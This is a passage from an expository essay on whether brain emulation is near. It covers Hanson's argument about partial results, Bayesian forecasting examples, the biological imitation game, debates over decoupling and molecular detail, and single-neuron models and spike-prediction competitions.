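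A partial result is evidence that the models are close if it is more likely when they are close than when they are far away. The strong conclusion, that partial results carry no information, therefore requires every result from experiments on cells, circuits and animals to be equally likely in both cases. That is hard to believe. If every detailed simulation of brain tissue developed seizure-like activity within a second, for example, few people would think sufficient models were just as likely to be close as before.

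The weak conclusion still allows forecasters to learn slowly. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.2 that cell models will be sufficient by 2060. A result that is twice as likely if this is true as if it is false would raise the probability to one third. Four independent results of that strength would raise it from 0.2 to 0.8. But the results may not be independent. Four models that match the same kind of recording from the same kind of tissue could all omit the same thing, and would then count for little more than a single result.

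Hanson appears to hold the weak version, since he says "about a century" and would have no grounds for that estimate if he thought there was no evidence at all.

### An example with an unknown number of features

Nobody knows how many features a cell model needs to be good enough for emulation. If researchers have modelled some of the necessary features and the emulation still doesn't work, they know only that at least one is missing. Their estimate of how many remain depends on what they assumed about the total before they started.

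One forecaster assumes that N is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20, so the expected number of features is 10.5 at the start. After five features without success, N must be between 6 and 20, which leaves between 1 and 15 features to add, or 8 on average. After ten, the average is 5.5. Because N has a maximum, each failure slightly lowers the number of features the forecaster expects to remain.

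A second forecaster sets no maximum, and assumes that the chance of N exceeding n is 1/(n + 1). After n features without success, the chance that a further r features will still not be enough is

P(N > n + r | N > n) = (n + 1)/(n + r + 1).

This falls to one half when r = n + 1. The median number of features remaining is therefore 6 after five features and 11 after ten. (The average is infinite, so it is not useful here.) Each failure suggests to this forecaster that the list is longer than it first seemed.

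The same ten failures therefore support opposite forecasts, but they fit the first forecaster's expectations better. The first forecaster gave a 1 in 2 chance that ten features would not be enough, while the second gave only a 1 in 11 chance. Someone who began undecided between them should now favour the first by 5.5 to 1.

A third forecaster avoids this difficulty by assuming that the chance of N exceeding n is 10/(n + 10). Like the first forecaster, the third gives even odds that ten features are too few, so the failures give no reason to prefer either. But once ten features have proved too few, the first forecaster expects to need between five and six more, while the third expects to need 20 more.

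| Features modelled without success | First forecaster: median remaining | Second forecaster: median remaining | Third forecaster: median remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 11 | 20 |

One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested, as a rule of thumb, that it is always safe to bet that a biological system is more complicated than it currently looks. This fits the second and third forecasters' views. The first forecaster could answer that a cell has a limited number of parts, many of which probably don't matter for signalling, and the forecasters can't settle that dispute by counting failures.

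The number of remaining features does not translate directly into years either. If researchers deal with the easiest features first, the last one might take longer than the first ten together. The example also assumes that each failure shows only that the model is not yet good enough. Real failures may be more informative, and most replies to the argument depend on that being true.

### Koch and Buice's imitation game

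According to an essay in The New Atlantis, programmers can simulate a mind only once they know which physical properties of the brain they can leave out. If the only way to learn that is to build a working emulation, researchers would need a working emulation before they could build one. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay described a similar problem to the journalist Ed Yong (2019). Markram wanted to use his simulation to test ideas about the brain, but Lindsay thought those ideas would have to be very advanced before anyone could build the simulation. Engineers usually solve such circular problems by guessing, building something and correcting it, but to do that they need a way to tell which guess was wrong.

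Christof Koch and Michael Buice, of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, proposed one in the journal *Cell* in 2015. The Blue Brain Project had just published its simulation of a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The simulation contained about 31,000 cells and 37 million synapses, according to Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*. *A major proof of concept for brain simulation* (2015), an announcement from EPFL, which hosts the project, reported that the simulation's electrical behaviour matched that of real tissue in several experiments. Koch and Buice asked what such a match would establish about the level of detail. Bownds (2015) quotes their main passages in *Hoopla over a bit of rat brain…a complete brain simulation?*

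In a proposed test called the biological imitation game, experimenters give living tissue and its simulation the same input, and an observer who sees only the outputs tries to tell which is which. Everyone must first agree on what to measure, such as how often the cells fire. The modellers then add a mechanism only if a trained observer can detect its effect on those measurements.

Ion channels show how the rule works. Each channel in a real neuron opens and closes partly at random, but the Blue Brain model uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which treat thousands of channels as one smooth current. Koch and Buice reason that if observers can't tell the model's firing rates from the tissue's, molecular detail appears to be irrelevant to electrical activity. They suggest the same approach for the dendrites of large pyramidal cells, which can amplify signals as well as pass them on. A modeller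 could remove the amplification and check whether observers can then tell the model from the tissue.

The Brain Preservation Foundation took Koch and Buice to mean that playing the game is the only way to know whether such detail is needed. Koch and Buice make the milder claim that it is "a principled way" of addressing the question. Either way, the proposal goes against the third premise, because it replaces a single test of a finished brain with many tests of unfinished pieces. Each time a model passes without a feature, that is some evidence that modellers can leave the feature out.

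Koch and Buice compare brain simulation with weather forecasting, which has improved greatly since 1950 even though forecasters can't represent every process at every scale. Forecasters can check their predictions against whether it rained, but Koch and Buice acknowledge that brain simulation has no equally specific question to answer.

Szigeti and colleagues describe a similar game that the computer scientist David Harel had already proposed for a whole simulated worm. An expert chooses the conditions and measurements, experimenters test the real and virtual worms, and the expert receives both sets of data without labels. A pass applies only to the conditions tested. Richer surroundings make the test harder, and longer sessions could include sleep and learning. No pass is final, because biologists may later discover new ways to tell the worms apart.

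This is a problem for the strong version of Hanson's argument. If only a complete test counts, and no test is ever complete, nobody could recognise a working emulation even after building one. In practice people would accept an emulation once it had passed enough varied tests, so passing some of those tests must already be some evidence of how close the models are.

The game has its own weaknesses, mostly in the choice of measurements. Conscious Entities' *Markram's Electric Gland* (2015) warns that a modeller who assumes the brain's job is to produce certain electrical patterns, and then checks only for those patterns, will confirm the assumption whatever else the model leaves out. *How Blue is the Sky?* (Frégnac, 2021) points to recordings from living animals showing that different mixtures of excitation and inhibition can produce the same spikes. In what physiologists call shunting inhibition,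 open channels let incoming current leak away, often with little change in the cell's voltage. The neuron stays silent, so an observer who sees only spikes would think it was resting, although it will respond differently to its next input.

Frégnac also points out that some of Blue Brain's successes don't depend on its detail. The simulation produced spontaneous waves of activity like those in living brains, but large models at other levels of detail had produced them too.

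Testing one mechanism at a time can also mislead because two mechanisms may be able to substitute for each other. Removing either one then changes nothing, but removing both ruins the model. A laboratory that followed the rule carelessly could discard both. With 20 candidate mechanisms, there are 20 single removals to test, 190 pairs, and more than a million combinations in all.

### What the replies would have to show

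One reply to the argument is that failures come in degrees, and a partial failure can show which feature a model is missing. Szigeti and colleagues give an example. Real worms change their crawling speed when they find food, through a neural circuit that uses dopamine. OpenWorm's early simulations left out dopamine, so its developers expected them to miss that change of speed, but did not conclude that the simulations would be useless for everything else.

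But a score measures distance only if we know how it relates to the number of missing features. If each feature contributed an equal share of a perfect score, a score of 50% after ten features would mean that N was 20. Without that assumption, a score of 90% after ten could mean that one feature worth 10% was missing, or twenty worth half a percent each. Anyone who relies on graded failures therefore needs past cases in which scores on partial tests predicted how much work was left. The second premise matters here too, because the last missing feature might add almost nothing to the score and still be necessary for the brain to work.

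Researchers can test a worm or a fly far more completely than a person, and if an emulation of one passed those tests, they would learn which features were enough for that animal. That alone would refute the strong conclusion. How much they learned about human brains would depend on how far the same features carry over. Seung points out that the worm's 300 or so neurons fall into about 100 types, and that most of them don't spike. Almost every pair of neurons might need its own model, while a human brain repeats each type many times. Szigeti and colleagues also regard identical behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for emulation, since a mere simulation could achieve it.

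A researcher can also replace part of a living circuit with a model. *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* describes such an experiment on the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls a lobster's stomach. Experimenters connected a living neuron to a simulated one, so that each responded to the other, and the circuit still functioned. This is a more demanding test than comparing recordings, because the model's errors affect the living cell and return to the model as new input. But the circuit kept working partly by compensating for the simulated cell, which suggests that cell models don't have to be exact and that living tissue can mask their errors. In an emulation every cell would be a model, so researchers would have to show that the errors stay small without living cells to compensate for them.

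Even very good tests of individual cell models can leave doubt about whether the whole emulation will work. Suppose that the models of 20 cell types each have a fault, and that a laboratory's tests have a 95% chance of exposing each one, independently of the others. On average the tests will miss only one fault, but the chance that they find all 20 is about 36%, so more likely than not at least one will remain. If a single fault is enough to spoil the result, the laboratory's first emulation will probably fail despite all the faults it has found.

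### Why the argument favours neither early nor late dates

The argument supports neither pessimism nor optimism, because nobody can show whether the models are close or far away. A forecaster who goes from "we can't tell" to "it must be centuries" has also assumed, like the second or third forecaster, that a long search means a long list. One who expects success at any moment has assumed that the list is short or nearly finished.

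Taken alone, ignorance should widen a forecast in both directions. Suppose someone who had expected sufficient cell models in 30 to 50 years accepts the argument and widens the range to between 10 and 200 years, but still sees an even chance of success within 40. Success within 20 years and a wait of over a century both become more likely. The average wait will probably rise, because the date can move later by much more than it can move earlier.

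How far a discovery of new complexity should push back a forecast depends on how much complexity the forecaster had already allowed for. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that the finding about axons should hardly change anyone's predictions, because it was evidence against models that treat neurons as very simple machines, and few people had believed in those anyway. It also left open the possibility that the behaviour of single neurons is mostly noise, and that an emulation could work with larger groups of cells instead.

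Hanson's figure of a century must therefore rest on something besides the argument. One possible basis is that modellers who never find the right simplifications could simulate molecules instead. Going by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, supercomputers would be fast enough for this in about 104 years if their speed kept tripling every two years. That would limit the wait for computers, but only if growth continued unbroken for a century, and faster computers would not provide the scan. Seung, who calls simulating every atom of a brain "almost beyond imagining", sees no clear way to measure all the atoms' starting positions and velocities.

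## Theoretical arguments about how simple a sufficient cell model can be

Hanson is also optimistic on theoretical grounds. A brain cell's chemistry is extremely complicated, but he expects the part of the cell's behaviour that matters to the brain to be fairly simple.

### The decoupling argument

Cells contain a lot of machinery for reproducing, defending themselves and staying alive. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that a cell model can leave most of this out, because the brain needs a cell only to take signals in, change its internal state and send signals out.

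A simplified cell model can work only if the machinery it omits does not interfere much with the signals. Hanson explained why he expects this in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, an Overcoming Bias post from January 2011. He defines a signal processor as a system designed to maintain an intended relation between particular inputs and outputs. Any physical signal processor has far more degrees of freedom (independent ways its parts can vary) than the signals it handles. The atoms in a radio, for instance, move in countless ways that should not affect the sound. Engineers therefore insulate a device's signals from the rest of its physics, which Hanson calls decoupling. For millions of years, natural selection has favoured brains that process signals well, so he expects their signals to be decoupled too.

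Suppose x is the part of a cell's state that carries signals and y is everything else. The cell's true rule for updating x is x(t+1) = F(I, x(t), y(t)), where I is the input. If the signals are decoupled from y, F hardly changes when y does, and a modeller can replace it with a simpler rule f(I, x(t)). Anything that alters the response, such as gene activity that changes a cell's excitability over hours, belongs in x.

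Hanson admits that nobody knows how many variables x contains. He is confident only that they are a tiny fraction of the cell's degrees of freedom, which could still be a large number. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, a model that tracks where every protein complex is (level 9) needs about 1/300,000 of the memory of one that tracks every molecule. But the level 9 model still needs a trillion times as much processing as a model with single spiking neurons. So even if decoupling is real, cell models could be very hard to build and run.

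The economist Bryan Caplan accused Hanson of mistaking a metaphor for a fact when he reasoned from "the mind is a computer" to "the mind can be uploaded". Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that he meant it literally, and that standard theories of signal processing apply to minds. Caplan replied on Econlib (2012) that these were "eccentric tautologies" rather than theories. Caplan has a point if "signal processor" means anything that turns inputs into outputs, because a cloud does that too. Hanson's argument needs a narrower meaning, a system shaped to maintain a particular relation between inputs and outputs.

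Even then, selection may not produce clean decoupling. The engineer Adrian Thompson found an example in the 1990s, when he evolved circuits on a reconfigurable chip. He started with random circuits and repeatedly selected those better at telling two tones apart. The final circuit worked well, but it performed worse when he disabled some components that had no wired path to its output. Selection had produced a circuit that relied on stray electrical effects an engineer would have suppressed.

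But Thompson evolved that circuit on one chip under steady conditions. Brains have to work in many individuals, despite fevers and chance differences in development, so selection should remove any dependence on the quirks of one brain, though not necessarily on side effects that occur in every brain. For example, neurons can influence their neighbours through electric fields, and brains could have evolved to use those fields.

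An experimenter could test decoupling by holding a cell's inputs and known signal variables steady while altering other molecular details. If this greatly changed the spikes of many cell types, it would seriously weaken Hanson's argument. A few such cases would only mean that models need to include more variables.

### Drugs, knocks and the early senses

As evidence of decoupling, Hanson notes that people keep functioning after a blow to the head or with odd chemicals in their blood. Even on moderate doses of drugs that interfere directly with neurotransmitters, people can still do most of what most jobs require. He thinks an emulation equivalent to a brain on mild drugs would be good enough to replace human workers, which is what interests him as an economist. Such an emulation might not satisfy someone who hoped to survive as one.

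Drugs are better evidence than knocks to the head because a drug changes every cell that has the matching receptor, usually in the same direction, much as a faulty cell model would. People can still work after taking some drugs, which shows that brains tolerate some errors shared by many cells. But general anaesthetics also act on a limited set of receptors, and they cause unconsciousness. A modeller has no general way to predict whether getting a receptor slightly wrong will have a tolerable effect or a disabling one.

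A brain's ability to cope with drugs may also depend on mechanisms that a simple model would omit. Neurons adjust their own excitability and their synapses to keep the brain's activity within a healthy range. If these adjustments are how a brain copes with a drug, a model without them could be far more fragile than the brain. Experimenters could test this by blocking the adjustments in living tissue and then applying the drug. If the tissue could no longer cope, Hanson's evidence would support only models that include the adjustments.

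Hanson also says that what cells do for the brain seems "pretty simple" in the parts that first process sight and sound. But modellers may have succeeded there first because those cells are simple. If modellers could handle only simple cell types, every finished model would be simple, whether 30% of cell types were simple or all of them were. Success with cell types chosen at random would be much better evidence for Hanson's view, and repeated failure with them would count against it.

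### What cochlear implants show

Hanson's main practical example is the cochlear implant, an artificial ear that about 200,000 people were using by his count in 2011. In a healthy ear, hair cells in the cochlea turn vibrations into signals in the auditory nerve. An implant bypasses these cells by dividing the sound from a microphone into frequency bands and stimulating the nerve directly with electrodes. Many users can follow speech, even though an implant usually has only 12 to 22 electrodes and a healthy cochlea has about 3,500 of the hair cells that send most of the signals. The brain can evidently make good use of a greatly simplified input, and the implant's designers did not have to model the chemistry of hair cells.

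The technology writer Timothy B. Lee argued in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (2011) that the artificial ear is a poor example. Engineers knew what an ear has to do, and they had known how to turn sound into electrical signals for more than a century. They did not make artificial ears by scanning natural ones and copying them cell by cell. Nobody has a comparable description of what most cortical neurons are supposed to do.

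A reader of Overcoming Bias added that artificial ears work more because of the brain's plasticity than because their output is accurate. New users typically need months to learn to interpret the sound. The lobster experiment has a similar problem, since living cells made up for the shortcomings of the simulated one. An emulated brain could adapt this way only if its cell models already had good rules for plasticity.

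Hair cells also sit at the entrance to the nervous system, so their errors mostly pass inward. But cortical neurons form loops, so an error in one cell's output can return to it as input.

Hanson expected artificial eyes to provide further proof soon. A retinal implant called Argus II went on sale in Europe in 2011, but its 60 electrodes gave users only coarse patterns of light. One reason is that the retina does more processing than the cochlea. It has many types of cell that send the brain different kinds of signal, and an electrode excites neighbouring cells of several types at once. Crude substitutes have so far worked better where the missing cells had a simple, well-understood function.

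An implant that replaced a patch of cortex with cell models would be a fairer test. It would strongly support Hanson if it worked at once, before the surrounding brain had time to adapt, and would count against him if it failed even though each model matched the recordings from its own cell.

### Jones on molecules

The physicist Richard Jones argues in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, on his blog Soft Machines, that brains lack the clean layers that make computers easy to emulate. He describes a chip at three levels: the electrons and ions in its materials, the transistors, and the digital logic. Engineers gave transistors sharp thresholds, so that many different arrangements of atoms produce the same ones and zeros. Nobody designed the brain this way, and its activity continually alters its hardware by changing the molecules at synapses.

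Jones concludes that the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule. A single protein can act as a logic gate, because one chemical can switch on or off the protein's effect on another. An amoeba finds food using networks of such proteins, and neurons inherited the same machinery. He therefore thinks a true simulation of a brain would have to work at the scale of molecules.

In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that bones, muscles and lungs are also made of molecules, yet engineers have built working substitutes for many organs without modelling them in molecular detail. He adds that some computer chips can be rewired, much as the brain's hardware changes with use, and that randomness, which Jones considers essential to molecular processing, is easy to emulate.

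The comparison with muscles is weak because a muscle's main output is a force, which takes only a few numbers to describe, while the molecules at a synapse may hold part of what an animal has learned. But Jones's conclusion does not follow either. If a thousand copies of a protein affect a synapse only through their average activity, one number can represent them all.

The dispute is therefore about how often such averages are good enough. Jones is probably wrong if neurons with the same averages but different arrangements of molecules respond alike in a wide range of conditions, and Hanson is probably wrong if their responses often differ.

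Another reader of Overcoming Bias argued that human engineers use clean layers partly so that they can understand their designs and explain them to colleagues, whereas evolution doesn't depend on anyone understanding its designs. So even if Hanson is right, the variables that matter might be far fewer than the molecules but still too many, or too strange, for people to find.

### Lee's weather analogy

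Lee had started the exchange with a broader attack on emulation in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*. He argued that programmers can emulate an old computer because its designers wrote a specification listing which operations matter. Brains have no specification, so a modeller has to guess which details to keep, and some guesses will be slightly wrong. Lee expected these small errors to "snowball" in a simulated brain, as they do in weather forecasts.

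In a chaotic system, a small error grows roughly exponentially at first. If it starts at e₀ and doubles every d days, its size after t days is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d).

If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, making the initial error ten times smaller keeps the forecast usable for only 6.6 more days. For the same reason, no one could predict a person's exact thoughts far in advance.

An emulation only has to stay within the range of what the original brain might have done, as Sandberg and Bostrom require. One of Lee's readers drew a comparison with atmospheric models, which can produce a realistic climate even though nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year. Another objected that many errors in simulations stay too small to matter.

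A narrower version of Lee's argument still holds. Errors in a model's rules matter even if nobody cares about predicting individual thoughts. A faulty rule for clouds can make a simulated planet too warm on average, however well the modeller measures today's weather. Similarly, a slightly wrong rule for inhibition might leave an emulated brain prone to seizures.

Modellers can look for them by changing the cells in a simulated circuit by about as much as the possible error in their measurements. If the circuit's behaviour stayed normal over long runs, that would be evidence against Lee. If changes that small often caused seizures or silence, that would be strong evidence for his view.

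Lee later accepted that his readers had good reasons to dislike the weather example, and he used protein folding instead. Biologists knew the parts of a protein and the chemistry that folds it, but he thought computers were unlikely to predict the folded shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. He warned that simulating 100 billion neurons might also never be practical, even with perfect knowledge of each one.

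That example is weaker now than when Lee used it. In 2020, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. It learned from shapes that biologists had already measured and did not simulate how each protein folds, so it weakens Lee's argument but gives little support to Hanson's method. Lee also relied on the fact that protein folding is "NP-hard", which means that its hardest cases would probably take any computer impractically long to solve. But the proteins found in nature need not be among those cases, and an emulation would only have to repeat steps that a brain already carries out. For a given cell model, the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells and synapses.

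### What a connectome leaves out

Miller bases his doubts on biology. In the article that Freethought Blogs quotes, he compares describing a synapse by one fixed strength to describing air traffic by the average number of flights between each pair of airports. He adds that each synapse is a molecular machine with more than 1,000 kinds of protein.

Axons also differ in speed and reliability, according to the passage of Miller's article in Hot Air's *Will you ever be able to upload your brain?* (2015). Dendrites differ in how strongly they respond to a synapse, depending on their shape and molecules. All of these parts keep adapting as the brain learns. Miller also mentions hormones and the brainstem chemicals that affect sleep and attention.

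This is a strong case against emulating a brain from a connectome alone, but Hanson expects scans to record a good deal of chemistry as well. The number of proteins also doesn't show how complex a cell model has to be. Some of the 1,000 proteins at a synapse may only hold it together, and others may work as a group that a modeller can describe with one variable. To judge the complexity required, Miller would need to know how many variables remain after such simplifications.

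Miller expects emulation to take thousands or even millions of years, while the Brain Preservation Foundation thinks in terms of decades. The Foundation replied that the Blue Brain Project's models already represent hundreds of aspects of a neuron, and that later models can include hormones, brainstem chemicals and constant adaptation if these prove necessary. This answers the charge that modellers use a single fixed strength. It is less reassuring about other processes, because modellers can't add a process until someone finds out how it works.

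The Foundation also argues that the brain is unlikely to depend on individual molecules because it is very noisy. This is plausible, since a signal constantly disturbed by random molecular events can't reliably carry very fine detail. But a model can match the amount of noise and still get the average wrong. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equally strong inputs and the model's error for each is typically 10%. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they mostly cancel, and the total is off by only about 0.1%. But if the model makes every input 10% too strong, the total is also 10% too strong.

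Its last argument is that the brain has a lot of redundancy, so other parts can often take over when one fails. Redundancy helps when a few cells are faulty, but not when every cell that could take over has the same fault.

The Foundation would have to reconsider if experimenters found that changing a few molecules at a synapse reliably changed what an animal did. Miller's case would weaken if synapses that looked alike in a scan also behaved and learned alike. The link between a synapse's size and its strength is limited evidence for this, though it does not show how the strength will change.

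Part of the disagreement is about what the emulation is for. The Foundation discusses perineuronal nets, meshes of molecules around some neurons that may regulate how easily synapses change. If the nets affect how a person learns but don't store what the person has learned, someone who wanted to preserve memories might accept average nets in place of their own. Sandberg and Bostrom ask for a model with all the "relevant properties" of the brain, but the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum points out in *Everything and More* that the properties needed to reproduce beliefs may differ from those needed for conscious experience. A cell model sufficient for behaviour might therefore not satisfy someone who wanted a guarantee of consciousness.

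### Copying a brain without understanding it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, thinks people might one day emulate brains, but doubts they can do it by measuring cells and connecting models of them. He expects the first attempts to work incorrectly, and thinks researchers who don't know what a circuit is for would struggle to find the mistake, or even to tell that there was one.

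One of his examples concerns neurons that release the hormone oxytocin. During suckling, these neurons fire together in a short burst every few minutes, and the resulting pulse of oxytocin makes the milk flow. The behaviour is easy to describe, but the neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others needed decades to reproduce it from the properties of the cells, even though they knew exactly what they wanted to explain and could reach the neurons unusually easily. Their 2008 model had to include dendrites that release chemicals as well as receiving them, and signals that spread through the surrounding tissue without crossing a synapse. A modeller who didn't know about the bursts could have left out both without noticing a problem.

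The example also gives some support to Hanson's view. According to Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?*, Seung warned in his book that an upload might have to include every atom if signals outside synapses proved essential. The oxytocin model includes such signals without representing individual atoms. The right description took decades to find, but it was far simpler than the chemistry.

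Byrnes's second example is learning to avoid a food that was followed by sickness, which animals can do even when the sickness comes hours after the meal. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found two molecular changes, in a part of the cortex that handles taste, that may help to explain how animals bridge this gap. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after an animal tastes something new. One fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. A laboratory that recorded those neurons for ten minutes might see identical inputs produce different results and not know that a meal five hours earlier was the cause.

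Hanson gives the usual answer, which is that a person can write an emulator without understanding the programs that run on it. *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, uses the example of a Nintendo games console. Someone writing an emulator for it has to reproduce the console's basic operations but can ignore the quality of the silicon.

That is right about a finished emulation, but Byrnes is worried about how anyone would finish one. The console's designers documented its operations, and a mistake in the emulator may make a familiar game crash or look wrong. A modeller can compare a cell model with a living cell, but only under conditions somebody thinks to test.

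Hanson and Byrnes disagree less than they appear to. To check the oxytocin model, researchers needed to know that the neurons fire in bursts, which is much easier to discover than why they do. Recordings of many circuits could similarly give modellers behaviour to check their models against, without a theory of how the brain thinks. Byrnes also accepts a form of decoupling. He argues that if a circuit does something useful, the useful part of its behaviour can't be too complicated for people to understand and program in their own way. But he expects to find the simple description at the level of circuits, while Hanson expects it at the level of single cells.

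It would count against Byrnes if a circuit model built purely from measurements of separate cells reproduced a behaviour that the modellers had neither known about nor adjusted the model to produce, especially if this happened with many circuits. It would count against Hanson if circuit models built from thoroughly tested cell models kept failing until someone worked out what each circuit was for.

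### Are brain cells simpler than brains?

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson argues that emulation needs substitutes only for what brain cells do, while developers of ordinary AI have to find substitutes for nearly everything useful that a brain does.

Hanson noticed that many people were excited about AI and few about cell models, as if brains were simpler than brain cells. A whole brain can't be simpler than the cells it contains, but the best substitute for a brain could be simpler than the best substitute for a cell. That would require a way to produce human-level intelligence that is far simpler than the brain, and almost every attempt to simplify brain cells would have to fail. He finds this combination unlikely and bets that cell models can be simpler than models of whole brains.

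Even if he is right that cell models are simpler than a substitute for the whole brain, they could still be centuries away. They may also take longer to develop than the substitute, because the time depends on money and on how quickly researchers can test their ideas. AI developers can often find out within days whether a change has improved their system, whereas cell modellers have no agreed way to score how well a model meets the needs of an emulation.

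The number of cell types matters too. Byrnes suspects the brain has so many peculiar kinds of cell and synapse that modelling them all could take as many separate projects as working out what its circuits do. He estimates that it has at most hundreds or a few thousand functional parts, because about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the brain and the rest of the body. If he is right about both numbers, Hanson's method loses much of its advantage.

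Hanson also wrote that successful artificial systems could do only a small range of human tasks, which is no longer true. Single AI systems can now write, translate, program and prove theorems, and their developers did not need accurate models of brain cells. People can therefore build substitutes for much of what brains do before they have sufficient cell models, but this is weak evidence about how complicated cells are.

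Those AI systems aren't simple either, since the largest have something like a trillion parameters. If the brain had 10,000 cell types and the shared rules for each needed a million parameters, the whole set would need 10 billion, about a hundredth as many as the largest AI systems. But AI developers can set their parameters automatically using huge amounts of text and other data, while neuroscientists would have to get most of theirs from experiments on living cells. Hanson would lose his bet if an AI system could do everything useful that a human brain does with fewer parameters than a full set of sufficient cell models.

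## Laboratory tests of single-neuron models

Experiments can settle part of the dispute about how simple a cell model can be. Laboratories have compared the spikes of models with those of hundreds of living cells, mostly from the cortex of rats and mice. Models with only a few adjustable parameters have often predicted most of the spikes that could be predicted, but these tests last seconds and take place under artificial conditions.

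### Three kinds of neuron model

The leaky integrate-and-fire model treats a neuron as a single point with one voltage. Between spikes, the voltage follows

C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + I(t).

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, t is time, and I is the current flowing in from synapses or an electrode. C is the membrane's capacitance, its ability to store charge. E is the resting voltage, and g is the leak conductance, a measure of how easily charge escapes. When V reaches a threshold θ, the model registers a spike, resets V to a lower value and usually cannot fire again for a few milliseconds. *Neuronify*, a paper on teaching software, describes this as the most commonly used model of a spiking neuron.

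Suppose a cell has a capacitance of 200 picofarads, a leak conductance of 10 nanosiemens, a resting voltage of −70 millivolts and a threshold of −50 millivolts. A steady current of 300 picoamperes pushes the voltage towards −40 millivolts, so it crosses the threshold after about 22 milliseconds. If the voltage then returns to −70 and immediately starts rising again, the model fires about 45 times a second for as long as the current lasts. Many real cortical neurons fire quickly at first and then slow down, which neuroscientists call adaptation. A modeller can add adaptation by raising the threshold after each spike and then letting it drift back.

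One electrode at the cell body is enough to fit a model of this kind. Currents too weak to cause spikes reveal the resting voltage, leak and capacitance, and short pulses reveal the threshold. Fitting adaptation also requires responses to closely spaced pulses or to currents that make the cell fire repeatedly.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, explains how the spike itself arises:

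C dV/dt = I(t) − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L).

The three subtracted terms are the currents through sodium channels, through potassium channels and through the leak. Each g is the largest conductance that the channels of one kind can provide, and each E is the voltage at which their current changes direction. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Each follows an equation of the form

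dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m,

where α and β are the rates at which closed gates open and open gates close. Both depend on the voltage, and each variable has its own pair. As the voltage rises, sodium gates open and push it higher still, until the slower h and n bring it down again. The modeller doesn't have to add a rule for spikes.

This model requires much more data, because the modeller must know how fast each kind of channel opens and closes at each voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley held a squid's giant axon at a series of voltages and measured the current at each, changing the salts outside the axon to separate the sodium current from the potassium current. Mammalian neurons have many more kinds of channel, so modellers usually take the channels' speeds from published experiments on other cells and fit only the amount of each channel to the cell they are modelling.

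A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into linked segments, each with its own voltage:

C_k dV_k/dt = I_k(t) − J_k + Σ_j g_jk(V_j − V_k).

Here k is the number of a segment, C_k is its capacitance, V_k is its voltage and I_k is the current that synapses or electrodes supply to it. J_k is the total current through its channels and leak, usually calculated from Hodgkin–Huxley equations. The sum covers every neighbouring segment j, and g_jk is the conductance between segments j and k. Short, thick segments conduct better than long, thin ones, so the modeller needs the cell's three-dimensional shape.

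The modeller also needs the density of each kind of channel in each part of the cell, which an electrode at the cell body cannot measure directly. *Structure and function of axo-axonic inhibition* fitted 43 parameters per neuron, with eleven kinds of channel. It assumed each kind of channel had the same density throughout a major section of the cell, such as the upper dendrites. Because many tracings had a broken axon or none, it replaced the axon with a stub 60 micrometres long.

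### The spike-prediction competitions

From 2007 to 2009, anyone could enter a neuron model in an annual competition that began at EPFL. *A benchmark test for a quantitative assessment of simple neuron models* (Jolivet, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2008) describes the first one. The organisers had recordings of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, kept alive in a slice of tissue. An electrode at the cell body had delivered randomly fluctuating currents, each lasting 6.8 seconds and repeated four times. The organisers published eight of the currents with the neuron's responses so that contestants could tune their models. They also published four other currents without the responses, and contestants had to predict when the neuron had fired.

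A predicted spike was correct if it fell within 2 milliseconds of a real one. The score was

Γ = (N_c − N_r) / [½(N_data + N_model)(1 − 2νΔ)].

N_c is the number of correct predictions, N_data the number of spikes the neuron fired, and N_model the number the model fired. Δ is the 2-millisecond window. N_r = 2νΔN_data is the number of correct predictions that random spikes at an average rate of ν would produce. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 is perfect.

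A neuron does not respond identically when it receives the same current twice, so the organisers also scored the neuron's own responses against one another. They treated this score as a ceiling and divided each model's score by it. Suppose a neuron and a model each fire 200 spikes in 20 seconds, and 150 of them match. After correcting for the 8 matches expected by chance, the model scores 0.74. If two of the neuron's own responses share 170 spikes, the ceiling is 0.84, and the model reaches 88% of it. The ceiling depends heavily on the input. In the 2007 data it ranged from 0.22 to 0.89, because strongly fluctuating currents make a neuron spike at consistent times, while nearly constant currents allow the timing to vary.

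The best entry in 2007 scored 0.72 after this correction, and a model that the organisers ran themselves scored 0.82. Such a test can easily mislead, however. Two contestants from Kyoto scored 0.66 that year without using any neuron model. For each test current, they picked the published recording whose current had the most similar mean and variance, and copied its spike times. On the three currents to which the neuron responded reliably, they scored 0.84, as high as any real model. The method worked because the organisers had made all the currents from the same sequence of random numbers and changed only the mean and the size of the fluctuations.

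In the 2008 contest, the electrodes imitated synapses more closely by delivering a current that changed with the neuron's voltage, as the current through real synaptic channels does. *The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition* (Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues, 2008) reports a winning score of 91.4% of the ceiling, plus or minus 7. A plain leaky integrate-and-fire model scored 48.2%. All the leading models whose design is known had adaptation or a moving threshold.

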